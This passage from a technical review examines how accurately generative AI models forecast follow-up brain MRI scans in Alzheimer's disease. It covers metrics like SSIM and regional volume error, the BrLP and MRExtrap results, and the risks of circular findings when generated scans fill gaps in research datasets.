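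The scanned people must also represent those who were not scanned. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the generator predicted a loss of 3.56%, and the 90 who returned had lost the same amount on average. The correction is therefore zero, and the estimate stays at 3.56%, which misses the faster decline of the patients who dropped out. Song and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price. All the methods they tried gave biased answers, including an analysis of the real prices alone, and the bias generally grew with the strength of the selection. When absence depends only on recorded characteristics, variants of the method can correct the imbalance by giving more weight to scanned people who resemble the missing ones, but they cannot correct it when absence depends on the decline itself.

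A study can meet this condition by choosing at random whom to scan again. A cohort study short of money might scan everyone at baseline and a random 40% two years later. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, for every 100 participants, the 40 real follow-up scans and 100 predictions together would be as informative as 47 real scans. Anyone in the chosen 40% who was too ill to come would still be missing, so the study would have to find out why people missed their second scan.

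## How closely generated scans match the real follow-up scans

The hypothetical trials above assumed that a generator misjudges brain loss by half a percentage point on average. Developers can measure a real generator's error because cohorts such as ADNI include pairs of scans taken years apart. They exclude some participants from training, then give the trained generator only the early scan from each of these participants and compare its prediction with the real later scan.

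### How developers score a prediction

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference in brightness between matching voxels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images instead. For a patch $x$ of the real scan and the matching patch $\hat{x}$ of the generated one,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

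where $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark areas. The score for a whole scan is the average over its patches, and two identical scans score 1.

Most developers also compare regional volumes, which they measure on both scans and divide by the volume of the whole brain. The error for region $r$ is then

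$$\text{error}_r = 100 \times \left| \frac{V_r}{V_{\text{brain}}} - \frac{\hat{V}_r}{\hat{V}_{\text{brain}}} \right|$$

averaged over all test scans. The unit is a percentage of total brain volume, so the numbers look tiny. In a brain of 1,100 millilitres, an error of 0.02% is 0.22 millilitres, which is nearly 4% of a pair of hippocampi that together measure 6 millilitres. The formula drops the sign of the error, so the score doesn't show whether the generator predicted too much loss or too little.

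### BrLP's errors by diagnosis

Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì (2025), in *Brain Latent Progression*, held out 15% of their 2,805 people, about 420, for testing. In the full set of 11,730 scans, follow-up visits came an average of 4.3 years after the first. They also ran an external test on 2,257 scans of 962 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) in the United States, none of which were used in training. The table gives the results for their model, BrLP, from a single baseline scan, with volume errors as a percentage of total brain volume.

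| Group | SSIM, internal | Hippocampus, internal | Ventricles, internal | SSIM, external | Hippocampus, external | Ventricles, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.914 | 0.022 | 0.248 | 0.909 | 0.024 | 0.213 |
| Cognitively normal | 0.916 | 0.017 | 0.175 | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.173 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.915 | 0.019 | 0.225 | 0.907 | 0.029 | 0.261 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.910 | 0.031 | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.036 | 0.372 |

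On the internal test, BrLP's volume errors were 19 to 25% lower on average than those of three older generators. But its hippocampal error was almost twice as large in people with Alzheimer's disease as in healthy people, and its ventricular error was more than twice as large. Puglisi and colleagues infer that BrLP probably underestimates how far the disease progresses. That is plausible, but the errors are unsigned, so they can't show whether the predicted volumes were too large or too small. Greater variation among patients would also make their errors larger, and Puglisi and colleagues name it as a likely cause.

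Hippocampal error was higher in the external NACC data than in the internal dataset in every diagnostic group, by about a quarter in healthy people, by half in people with mild cognitive impairment and by a sixth in people with Alzheimer's disease. The overall error rose only from 0.022 to 0.024 because 72% of the NACC participants were cognitively normal at their last visit, compared with 44% in the internal dataset, and healthy brains are easier to predict. In a trial that enrols only patients, errors are likely to be closer to those in the bottom rows of the table.

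Even the results in those rows may be too optimistic, because BrLP assumes the person's final cognitive status, which nobody knows at the first visit. Puglisi and colleagues hope to replace this assumption with a model of how diagnoses change.

### Why a high similarity score can miss the disease

Because BrLP appeared to be biased towards healthy ageing, Puglisi and colleagues ran it again on the Alzheimer's patients, this time with the label "cognitively normal". SSIM did not distinguish the scans generated with the wrong label from those generated with the correct one. In the internal test set, with one baseline scan per person, SSIM was 0.907 with either label, and MSE was also unchanged. The hippocampal error rose from 0.031 to 0.035, a statistically significant difference. In the external set, SSIM stayed at 0.898, while the hippocampal error rose from 0.036 to 0.039.

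The hippocampal error rose only slightly, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding that BrLP's output depends only weakly on the diagnosis it receives. When BrLP had several earlier scans of each person, the wrong label made no significant difference to the hippocampus. Puglisi and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary model could then estimate the patient's rate of decline from the earlier visits, whatever the label.

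SSIM is insensitive to this kind of error because the hippocampus is so small. At BrLP's resolution, two hippocampi of 3 millilitres each fill about 1,800 of the image's 2.2 million voxels, so a 3% loss affects only around 50 voxels. Slight differences in brightness, or cortical folds a fraction of a millimetre out of place, affect many thousands. In the internal Alzheimer's group, CounterSynth, a 2023 generator that warps the baseline scan, had a far lower SSIM than BrLP (0.838 against 0.910) but a significantly smaller hippocampal error (0.024 against 0.031).

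A more demanding test compares the predicted change with the real change. In *Forecasting Future Anatomies*, Farki, Moradi and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks to predict grey-matter maps two years ahead and tested them on 140 people from ADNI. They subtracted the baseline image from both the real and the predicted follow-up, then calculated how well the two maps of change correlated across the brain. Every network had an SSIM of about 0.99, but the highest correlation between predicted and real change was 0.253. The network with that correlation had a higher MSE than three of the other four networks trained on the same data. Farki and colleagues conclude that MSE alone may not be a reliable guide to forecast quality.

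Shiferaw and colleagues, from the same Finnish institute, then trained a generator partly to maximise this correlation. The correlation reached 0.478 across the brain, which accounts for about 23% of the variation in change from voxel to voxel, and 0.503 within the hippocampus. The SSIM was 0.979. The newer model has a lower SSIM than the earlier one but nearly twice the correlation, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used images of different resolution.

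No forecast could reach a correlation of 1, because the real maps of change contain measurement noise as well as atrophy. Correlation can also overrate a forecast, because it measures the pattern of atrophy but ignores the amount, which a drug trial needs to be right. A forecast that showed exactly half the true loss at every voxel would correlate perfectly with the truth. In Shiferaw and colleagues' test, the correlation rose from 0.444 at two years to 0.582 at ten, while errors in the size of the change generally grew.

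Some developers still publish only image-similarity scores. The diffusion generator CLIMB (Dao, Taqiyuddin and colleagues, 2026) reached an SSIM of 0.9433 on ADNI, against 0.9209 for BrLP on the same test set. Dao and colleagues did not measure regional volumes on the generated scans. They acknowledge that SSIM and MSE are insufficient, and that methods tuned to them may do worse in anatomical analysis.

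### Giving everyone the average rate of change

If generators mainly preserve the baseline scan and add typical ageing, a very simple forecast should do nearly as well. Kapoor, Macke and Baumgartner (2025), in *MRExtrap*, tested one. Like BrLP, their method compresses each scan into a code. They noticed that the codes of one person's successive scans lie roughly on a straight line, so they calculated the average yearly change in the code, $\mu$, over the whole training cohort, healthy and ill together. The forecast is

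$$z_{\text{later}} = z_{\text{baseline}} + \mu \times \text{years}$$

and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Everyone receives the same $\mu$, whatever their diagnosis. For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues trained two networks to estimate an individual rate from the person's baseline scan. They predicted scans two to four years ahead for 178 ADNI participants, with these errors as a percentage of total brain volume:

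| Rate of change in the forecast | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.020 | 0.322 | 0.509 | 0.399 |
| Individual, from a simple network | 0.022 | 0.310 | 0.619 | 0.443 |
| Individual, from a diffusion model | 0.021 | 0.261 | 0.639 | 0.376 |

The average rate was at least as good as the individual rates for the hippocampus and clearly better for grey matter. The diffusion model did better on the ventricles, though the evidence was weak ($p<0.1$). For the hippocampus, the average rate had a third of the error that Ravi and colleagues published for 4D-DANI-Net on the same people. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the average rate as a baseline for future work and suspect that one scan contains too little information to predict how fast a person will change.

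A low volume error isn't evidence that a generator can distinguish fast decliners from slow ones. A forecast that gives everyone the same rate of decline has a hippocampal error as low as that of the learned individual forecasts, but it contains almost no information about who will decline faster than average, so it would add almost nothing to a trial as a prognostic covariate.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether a person's earlier scans improved predictions in a small group whose scans covered at least six years (24 people in the text, 32 in a figure caption). They started from the average rate of decline and updated it with one, two or three of the person's earlier scans. The mean error stayed about the same or rose slightly. Rates of decline had changed between the early and later years, particularly in people with cognitive impairment, so an accurate estimate of past decline could still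 predict later decline poorly.

Other developers report gains from using earlier scans, but their comparisons change more than one thing at a time. Adding an auxiliary model fitted to each person's history cut BrLP's volume errors by 16%, but this was compared with BrLP without any auxiliary model. Ding and colleagues gave their generator, ProgFormer, a series of scans and compared it with rival generators that received only one. On ADNI, ProgFormer's average error over five regions was 0.192, compared with 0.236 for the best rival. On the OASIS cohort, the best rival's error was slightly lower, at 0.342 compared with 0.344 for ProgFormer. ProgFormer also differs from its rivals in design, so its advantage on ADNI could come from the additional scans or from the design.

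### The best results so far

AG-LDM, the generator developed by Wan and colleagues, has some of the lowest published errors. Its hippocampal error was 0.026 on 3,086 pairs of ADNI scans and 0.021 on 1,965 pairs from OASIS-3, a cohort it had never trained on. On OASIS-3 it had the lowest error of five generators in all four regions. As in its other tests, its input included the diagnosis from the follow-up date.

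Fu and colleagues tested InBrainSyn, their deformation method, on follow-up scans from OASIS-3 and report hippocampal errors of 0.014 in healthy people and 0.026 in people with Alzheimer's disease. BrLP's errors on the same scans were 0.021 and 0.033, so the error was again larger in patients. InBrainSyn's test included its own training scans, and BrLP had also trained on part of OASIS-3, so neither method was tested only on new people.

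Models have improved more slowly at matching brain volumes than at matching images. CounterSynth, the warping model from 2023, had a hippocampal volume error of 0.028 in Wan and colleagues' ADNI test, close to AG-LDM's 0.026. In Ding and colleagues' test with one baseline scan, the average regional volume error on ADNI was 0.234 for CounterSynth and 0.230 for the better version of ProgFormer.

Scores for the same generator also differ between laboratories. BrLP's hippocampal error was 0.022 in its developers' test, but Wan and colleagues measured 0.044 on ADNI and 0.060 on OASIS-3. They divided volumes by head size rather than brain size, which should, if anything, make the percentages smaller. Generators can therefore be ranked meaningfully only within one paper, where all of them were tested on the same scans. Even then, the developers had more reason to tune their own model carefully than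 the others.

External test results also need careful interpretation. In Shiferaw and colleagues' study, the correlation between predicted and real change fell only slightly on the Australian AIBL cohort, from 0.478 to 0.450, and SSIM rose from 0.979 to 0.985. But 79% of the AIBL participants were cognitively normal, compared with 40% in ADNI. Healthy brains change less, so an unaltered copy of the baseline scan would probably also have a higher SSIM in AIBL. Farki and colleagues tested on AIBL too, but the cohort had no two-year scans, so they extrapolated the 18-month scans to 24 months and used the results as ground truth.

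Any forecast should at least beat an unaltered copy of the baseline scan, but the main comparisons for BrLP, AG-LDM, ProgFormer, InBrainSyn, CLIMB and MRExtrap do not include one. Their developers compare them with other generators or with simpler versions of the same generator. *4DLoG* (2026), another diffusion generator for ageing brains, likewise uses SADM (an earlier diffusion model), BrLP and CounterSynth for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues' average rate comes closest to a "no change" forecast, but it still includes typical ageing.

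Researchers who forecast other kinds of brain or tumour scan do compare their models with a prediction of no change. *Patient, Place, Prior (P³)* (2026), on cancer imaging, describes "no change" as a competitive predictor for repeated MRI and builds a stronger baseline for its model to improve on. *Forecasting Brain Tracer Distribution from Pre-Contrast MRI* (2026) predicts how a contrast agent will later brighten the brain. A copy of the earlier scan had an average error of 0.089, compared with 0.036 for the better of the two neural networks, so the network predicted a large part of the change. Because the copy's error equals the average size of the real change, a rough check on the Alzheimer's generators is whether their error is well below the real change between scans.

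### The size of the errors compared with real atrophy

Take the 1,100-millilitre brain again, with 6 millilitres of hippocampus. The hippocampi make up 0.545% of it. Suppose that they shrink by 4% a year in Alzheimer's disease and by 1.5% a year in healthy old age. These are round figures for illustration, and they ignore the shrinkage of the brain as a whole, which would make the changes look smaller on this scale. Two years of Alzheimer's disease then remove 8% of the hippocampi, and

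$$0.08 \times 0.545\% = 0.044\%$$

of total brain volume. The table sets such changes beside BrLP's internal errors from a single scan.

| | Change after 2 years | Change after 4.3 years | BrLP's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.016% | 0.035% | 0.017% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.044% | 0.094% | 0.031% |

Over 4.3 years, the average interval in BrLP's dataset, the model's error is about half of the assumed change in healthy people and a third of the assumed change in patients. Over two years, a more realistic trial length, the same error would equal the whole change in healthy people and 70% of the change in patients. BrLP is probably more accurate over two years than its average error suggests, but Puglisi and colleagues did not report volume errors by interval. BrLP may well be more accurate than assuming no change over long intervals, but the published figures don't show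 how much more accurate it is over short ones.

Segmentation and image processing probably account for part of every error in the tables above, including those of the best generators. Fu and colleagues also tested Simul@trophy, a program that deforms the baseline scan according to an atrophy map measured on the person's real later scan. The program did not have to forecast the atrophy, yet its hippocampal errors were still 0.013 in healthy people and 0.018 in patients.

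For a trial, the size of the typical error matters less than $b$, the error that all predictions share. An average that ignores the signs of the errors gives only an upper limit on the size of $b$. BrLP's error of 0.031% in Alzheimer's disease corresponds to 5.7% of hippocampal volume in this example, so its $b$ could be anywhere from −5.7 to +5.7 percentage points. In most of the larger invented trials, half a point was enough to produce false findings. Developers could show how large $b$ is by publishing the average signed error for each diagnosis and interval, which they can calculate from the test scans they already have.

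### What BrLP's uncertainty score measures

A generator that flagged its own doubtful predictions would be safer to use. BrLP derives a score from the 64 codes it produces for each person. It calculates the standard deviation of each of the $D = 15{,}360$ numbers in the code across the $m$ runs, and averages the results:

$$u = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(z_{ij}-\mu_j\right)^2}$$

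A high $u$ means that the runs gave different results. Puglisi and colleagues found that $u$ grows with the number of years between the baseline scan and the target date, as it should. Predictions with a higher $u$ also had a higher MSE and a lower SSIM, and both associations were highly significant. The regression slopes against $u^2$ were 0.157 for MSE and −2.008 for SSIM, but the size of a slope depends on the units, so these numbers do not show how reliably a high $u$ identifies a bad prediction. Puglisi and colleagues did not test $u$ against errors in volume. MSE and SSIM, which they did test it against, stayed constant when the patients had the wrong diagnosis.

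A calibrated 90% interval for hippocampal volume is a range in millilitres that contains the real later volume for nine people in ten. The score $u$ can't serve as this interval because it is a single number with no anatomical unit. Developers could build an interval by decoding each of the 64 codes into a scan, measuring the hippocampus on each, and taking the range that covers the middle 90% of the volumes. They would then have to check its calibration by counting how often the real volume fell inside it.

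The interval from the 64 runs would probably be too narrow, because they share one trained network and the same predicted regional volumes. If the auxiliary model predicts too little hippocampal loss in a patient, all the runs use the same wrong volume and may give similar results. For MRExtrap, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues record how much the rate of change varied among real people in the training cohort. That variation is closer to the uncertainty that matters for a trial, but they use only the average rate for a person with one scan.

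### Tissue that appears or disappears

Most diffusion generators use an autoencoder to compress a scan and rebuild it, which alters the anatomy even when no ageing is simulated. Wan and colleagues measured this error by passing real baseline scans through the autoencoder. Averaged over eight versions of the autoencoder, grey-matter volume differed from the original by 3.4%, white matter by 4.1% and cerebrospinal fluid by 18.5%. When they penalised segmentation errors during training, the differences fell to 1.2%, 0.9% and 4.3%.

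Researchers who subtract a real baseline scan from a generated follow-up would count the autoencoder's distortions as change in the patient's brain. They could reduce this error by first passing the baseline scan through the same autoencoder, so that both images have similar distortions.

A distortion of this kind may explain a strange result from Wan and colleagues. They took 200 people who had stayed cognitively normal for more than seven years and used each generator to simulate how their brains would have looked had they developed Alzheimer's disease. AG-LDM shrank the hippocampus by 7.3% on average and enlarged the lateral ventricles by 35%, compared with 62% in a separate group who did develop the disease. BrLP instead enlarged the hippocampus by 8.1% and shrank the ventricles by 12%, and its results were almost the same when they simulated healthy ageing.

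A constant offset from compression would produce that pattern, though Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The way they trained and ran BrLP could also be responsible. Fu and colleagues used the version BrLP's developers released and measured hippocampal errors close to those Puglisi and colleagues had published. A team planning to use BrLP would need to check the direction of change on its own scans before trusting either account.

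Such errors are hard to notice by eye. In one Alzheimer's patient whom Wan and colleagues picked at random, BrLP and CounterSynth both generated a ten-year follow-up with smaller ventricles and a larger thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) than the real scan showed, yet both images looked like ordinary brains. They also cite earlier work in which synthetic scans of near-perfect visual quality still contained anatomical errors that experts struggled to detect. Dao and colleagues report that SADM made cruder errors, often adding false structures near the centre of the brain. They call for radiologists or neurologists to check generated scans, though their own evaluation did not include such a check.

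The published tests also concentrate on structures that every brain has. They measure the hippocampus, the ventricles and the main tissue types, but do not count strokes, tumours or other lesions. If compression erased a small old stroke from a patient's scan, the generated follow-up could still have a high SSIM and accurate volumes in every region the developers measured.

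## What happens when generated scans fill gaps in research datasets

Kulynych and colleagues contrast training data with trial data, and the same contrast applies to research datasets. Researchers who use generated follow-ups to train another model, such as a program that outlines the hippocampus, can test that model on real scans, but those who measure the generated scans to estimate how fast a disease progresses have no such check.

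### Generated follow-ups as training data

*SECONDGRAM* (Theodorou, Dadu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of the same name that fills gaps in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Of the 41,706 participants with a brain MRI, only 4,997 had a second one, on average 2.7 years later. The generator predicts 769 measurements from the second scan, such as the volume or thickness of a brain region, but not the image itself. It bases these predictions on the same measurements from the first scan and on the person's demographic details and medical history.

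The training data contained 3,597 real pairs of scans and 33,038 people with only one scan. For the latter, the model had to reproduce the measurements it received, sometimes with a little noise added. This taught it what a plausible set of brain measurements looks like, but 90% of its training examples therefore showed no change.

Theodorou and colleagues then tested SECONDGRAM on 1,000 other people who had real second scans. Each person's generated measurements correlated with the real ones at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for a standard diffusion model. The researchers did not compare these results with an unaltered copy of each person's first measurements, which might well have scored higher.

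The more useful test was whether the generated data improved another model. Theodorou and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise people with a history of stroke or parkinsonism (the group of movement disorders that includes Parkinson's disease). They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

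| Training data for the classifier | Parkinsonism | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| First scans only, from everyone | 0.927 | 0.535 |
| Real pairs only | 0.911 | 0.664 |
| Everyone, with gaps filled by a standard diffusion model | 0.946 | 0.710 |
| Everyone, with gaps filled by SECONDGRAM | 0.957 | 0.733 |

The test used real measurements from people outside the training set. SECONDGRAM received each person's diagnoses as inputs, so its generated measurements could contain hints about the label the classifier was learning, which would make a test on generated data worthless. The real measurements contain no such hints, so the improvement can't come simply from the classifier using them.

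The improvement for parkinsonism is uncertain because the dataset included only 107 people with the condition. If they were spread evenly across the training and test data, the test set would contain about 3 of them if the 107 covers all participants, or about 21 if it covers only those with two scans. The published confidence intervals are narrow (0.007 either side for SECONDGRAM), but they come from repeating the training 100 times with different random seeds. They measure how much the result varies between training runs and give little indication of how it would vary with different patients.

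*4DLoG* describes a similar experiment with whole images. Its developers took 512 ADNI participants who had fewer than four scans each and generated the missing scans, which would come to 1,052 by their counts. Adding these to the training set made a classifier better at distinguishing healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy improved for all three groups, however much real data they used.

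The developers also trained a program to outline the hippocampus, using scans from 53 people in OASIS-3. Adding one to three generated scans per person raised the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the program's outline and a reference outline, by up to 3%. This result is harder to interpret because the reference outlines came from another automatic program. The developers also describe splitting each enlarged dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test set may have included generated scans. All 53 people had at least four real scans, but the developers did not report a comparison with those, which would have shown how much of the benefit of real follow-ups the generated scans provide.

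Generated images don't always help. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on chest X-rays. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance, and some conditions became harder to detect. Replacing 5,000 real images with 5,000 generated ones lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for fractures. Generated follow-ups may be better training material than these wholly invented X-rays, but that too needs to be tested on real patients.

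### Datasets with a scan every six months

Some teams have released generated scans for others to use. *Synthetic healthy brain aging MRIs with segmentation masks* (Fu, Tzortzakakis and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,448 scans generated from 2,459 real scans of 700 healthy people in ADNI and OASIS-3. It simulates a study in which every participant is scanned every six months, and each generated scan has its brain structures outlined.

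Fu's group, which later developed InBrainSyn, had described the method in *Generative Aging of Brain Images with Diffeomorphic Registration* (2022). A program finds the smooth warp that turns a person's first scan into their last one, then stops the warp at regular points along the way. Each stop gives one generated scan. If $t$ is how far the warp has gone and $s$ is the point where it best matches the last scan, the generated scan's age is

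$$\text{Age}_t = \text{Age}_{\text{first}} + \frac{t}{s}\left(\text{Age}_{\text{last}} - \text{Age}_{\text{first}}\right)$$

This formula assumes that the brain changes at a steady pace between the two real scans. Many participants also had real scans in between, so Fu and colleagues matched each of those scans to the most similar generated one and compared its assigned age with the person's true age. With their best similarity measure, the typical error was 1.7 years in ADNI, where first and last scans were only about 3.6 years apart on average, and 2.8 years in OASIS-3. Part of this error may come from the matching, because scans taken six months apart look almost the same. Even so, the assigned ages are much less exact than the six-month spacing suggests.

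Fu and colleagues defend the assumption of steady change with a regression of assigned age on true age, in which $R^2$ was above 0.9. This is weak support because the participants were between 34 and 95 years old, and a generated scan's age always lies between the same person's first and last ages. The two ages would therefore agree closely across the whole group even if each brain had changed at an uneven rate.

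Other releases are less relevant to follow-up. *GenMIND* contains 18,000 synthetic sets of regional brain volumes generated from a model of healthy people, but no images or repeat visits. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency, released synthetic brain MRIs that its catalogue lists under brain atrophy and cortical thickness estimation.

Stanford HAI's *Generative AI Is Helping Stanford Researchers Better Understand Brain Diseases* (2025) describes BrainSynth, a generator that could expand a dataset of 100 scans to 5,000 for training other models. It also suggests that long-term studies could save money by scanning participants less often and simulating the brain between scans.

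Suppose a long-term study scans two people at the start and after four years, and both have lost 8% of their hippocampal volume. One lost 2% a year, while the other lost all 8% in the final year. A real scan at two years would show a 4% loss in the first person and none in the second, but a generator that assumes steady change would show about 4% in both. Using generated scans would save the cost of real ones, but the study would lose information about when the decline began, which is often what a long-term study is meant to find out.

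Kilian Pohl, who leads the Stanford work, cautions that generative models sometimes hallucinate and says the synthetic MRIs are, for now, only for training, not for testing or inference. Under that rule, researchers can train a model on simulated in-between scans but can't treat them as observations of the participants.

### Why measuring progression this way is circular

In a hypothetical study, a memory clinic has one scan from each of 500 patients with Alzheimer's disease and wants to measure how fast their hippocampi shrink. It generates a one-year follow-up scan for each patient, using a model trained on a cohort whose hippocampi shrank by 4% a year. The clinic's patients actually lose 2.5% a year, for reasons their first scans don't reveal, but the average loss measured from the generated scans is 4.0%. If the predicted losses have an SD of 1 percentage point, the 95% confidence interval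 runs from 3.9% to 4.1%.

The team would probably report that its result agrees with earlier research. It has to agree, because the 4% came from the earlier research by way of the generator. A second clinic with the same generator would get about the same figure and appear to confirm it. Real scans of 100 of the 500 patients would help only a little if the team pooled them with generated scans of the rest:

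$$0.2 \times 2.5\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 3.7\%$$

The 100 real scans on their own would have given about the right answer.

SECONDGRAM's results show that the same problem could arise with real data. Theodorou and colleagues compared real and generated changes in part of the substantia nigra, a small region that deteriorates in Parkinson's disease.

| Average change in volume | With parkinsonism | Without parkinsonism |
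|---|---|---|
| Real second scans | −2.36 mm³ | −1.76 mm³ |
| SECONDGRAM | −4.54 mm³ | −3.49 mm³ |

The SECONDGRAM paper describes the generated loss as "slightly larger", but it is almost twice the real loss in both groups. The paper emphasises that SECONDGRAM reproduced the difference between the groups: people with parkinsonism lost 30% more than the others in the generated data and 34% more in the real data. This may be enough for training a classifier, which depends on the groups differing in the right way, but it is no use for measuring the rate of loss. If researchers completed UK Biobank with SECONDGRAM, about 88% of the second scans would be generated. The average loss in people without parkinsonism would rise from 1.76 to about 3.3 mm³, assuming that the generator overestimates equally for people who never had a second scan.

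SECONDGRAM generates a plausible later scan without specifying how long after the first scan it would occur. Theodorou and colleagues left the time between scans out of the model because datasets often lack a date for a scan that never took place. The loss in the generated scans therefore cannot be converted into a yearly rate.

The scans that 4DLoG added to ADNI have similar limits. Its developers randomly chose the age at each missing visit from the typical ages for the person's diagnosis, and assumed that nobody's diagnosis changed. A classifier can learn from these scans, since each is meant to match its diagnostic label. But they are unsuitable for studying how people move from mild cognitive impairment to dementia, because the generated data include no such changes.

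Hiding real scans and trying to recover them is a sound way to check a method before using it to fill gaps. *The Anatomy of Synthesis* (Kaushik, 2025) does this with ADNI in the chapter "Synthesize, then Analyze". Its generator, SynBADD, had an average error of 1.86% in hippocampal volume, compared with 5.65% for a competing method, NODER, which tended to underestimate atrophy. If a team filled ADNI's gaps with NODER, Alzheimer's disease would probably appear to progress more slowly than it does. Even SynBADD's error is larger than the 1.5% yearly hippocampal loss assumed for a healthy older person in the earlier example.

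Researchers can legitimately use artificially altered scans to test a measuring tool, because they know what change it should detect. *Homology-based Morphometry of Brain Atrophy* (2026) describes a new way to measure tissue loss from the shape of the brain. To check it, the researchers removed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the outermost layer of brain voxels from scans of healthy ADNI participants, then confirmed that their measures changed in the expected direction. They drew no conclusions from this test about how real brains age.

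### When generated and real scans get mixed up

Even if the team that generates the scans uses them properly, a researcher who later merges several downloaded datasets may not notice that one of them is synthetic. Looking at the images is unlikely to help. Fu and colleagues showed a neuroradiologist with 16 years of experience 65 real scans and 135 generated ones. He identified 63.5% correctly, less than the 67.5% he would have scored by calling every scan generated, and mistook 49 of the generated scans for real ones. The usual processing for research had removed the skull from the images, so he had less information than he would have in a hospital, but later users of the dataset would see the same processed images.

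Accidentally mixing real and generated scans causes the same circular estimates and false findings described earlier, but nobody knows to look for them. It can also invalidate the tests that make generated training data safe. If a person's real scan is in the test set and a generated version of the same brain is in the training set, the model has in effect been trained on part of the test set. This could easily happen with ADNI, because many researchers use its scans and several generators produce new versions of them.

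Future generators may also be trained on this mixture of real and synthetic scans. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause model collapse, in which generative models get worse as they train on the output of earlier ones. However, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that most studies trained each new model on synthetic data alone, which is a more extreme situation than training on a mixture.

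He and colleagues did the same with chest X-rays over four generations. The share of men in the generated images rose from 53% to 70%, ages clustered in late middle age, and signs of pneumonia became rarer. Including real images in each round of training reduced the drift, but adding more generated ones did not. Nobody has shown this effect in follow-up brain scans. If it occurred there, the data would probably lose unusual courses of disease, such as very fast decline. *Multi-Task Diffusion Approach For Prediction of Glioma Tumor Progression* (2025), which uses generated follow-ups to train a model of brain tumour growth, describes two precautions: training the follow-up generator only on real scans and limiting the ratio of generated to real scans in the final training set.

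All of these safeguards depend on knowing which scans are real. The download page for the 6,448 ageing scans lists their origin as "Synthetic" and has a notice that a generative AI model created them, but the files can be shared without that page. *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) puts the label inside the file by adding a "Synthetic Data" field, set to YES or NO, to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Anything made from a flagged image should carry the flag too. Other fields can't reliably identify synthetic scans, because a synthetic file may name the scanner model it imitates.

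The DICOM field that flags a scan as generated is optional, so a file without the flag could be either real or generated. According to the DICOM standard, the flag also won't stop anyone who intends to deceive. A more ordinary problem is that researchers usually convert DICOM files to a simpler format, NIfTI, before analysing them, and NIfTI has no dedicated field for the flag. They then reduce each scan to a row of volumes in a table. Unless the table has a column for the flag, it is lost before anyone calculates a rate of atrophy.

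A label that marks scans as generated lets researchers exclude them, but using them safely takes more information. A record of the baseline scan behind each generated one would let researchers put both in the training set or both in the test set. They would also need to know which generator produced the scan, whose scans it was trained on, and what diagnosis and age it was given as inputs. With those details, the memory clinic in the invented study could have traced its 4% back to the training cohort.

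## Whether the models work for people missing from the training cohorts

The memory clinic in the invented study measured the wrong rate of atrophy because its patients declined more slowly than the people in the training cohort. The same error can affect one group of patients within a study, where it is harder to notice because the average for the whole study may still be right. The risk is greatest for people who rarely appear in the training data.

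### Who takes part in ADNI, OASIS-3 and AIBL

Most follow-up generators were trained on ADNI, often combined with OASIS-3 and AIBL. ADNI recruits through research centres in the United States and Canada. OASIS-3 comes from a single centre in St Louis, Missouri, and AIBL enrols people aged 60 or over in Melbourne and Perth. So none of the three datasets includes scans from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

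ADNI has recruited in phases, and *Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages* (2026) gives the make-up of each one:

| Phase | Participants | White | Black | Hispanic | Average years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 819 | 93% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 15.5 |
| ADNI-GO | 131 | 90% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 15.8 |
| ADNI2 | 790 | 92% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 16.3 |
| ADNI3 | 696 | 77% | 15% | 8.3% | 16.4 |
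| ADNI4 | 596 | 50% | 35% | 13% | 15.8 |

Hispanic participants can be of any race, so the columns overlap. In the four phases before ADNI4, 88% of participants were white. Sixteen years of education is roughly a university degree. Only 16% of earlier participants had 12 years or fewer, according to Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core*. Ages ranged from 50 to 91, with an average of 73, according to Aisen, Donohue and colleagues (2024), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*.

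Participants are also healthier than many people with dementia. ADNI1 required good general health apart from memory problems. ADNI4 has looser rules, but it still excludes people who have Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, epilepsy or a brain tumour, recently had major depression, live in a nursing home or cannot have an MRI scan. It also excludes anyone whose baseline scan shows damage too large for the analysis software to handle, such as a large stroke. Rivera Mindt and colleagues note that the stricter rules of earlier phases disproportionately excluded underrepresented groups, partly because these groups have more coexisting illness.

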